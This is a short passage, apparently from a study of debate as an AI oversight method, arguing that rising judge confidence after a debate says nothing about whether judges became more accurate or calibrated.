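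None of these measurements shows how often judges are right, whether they are calibrated, or which of two oversight methods leads to better verdicts. Confidence can also rise among judges who are wrong, as it did in the COVID-19 experiment. If average confidence in the chosen answer rises from 60% to 80% after a debate, accuracy may therefore have risen to 80% or fallen to 40%.
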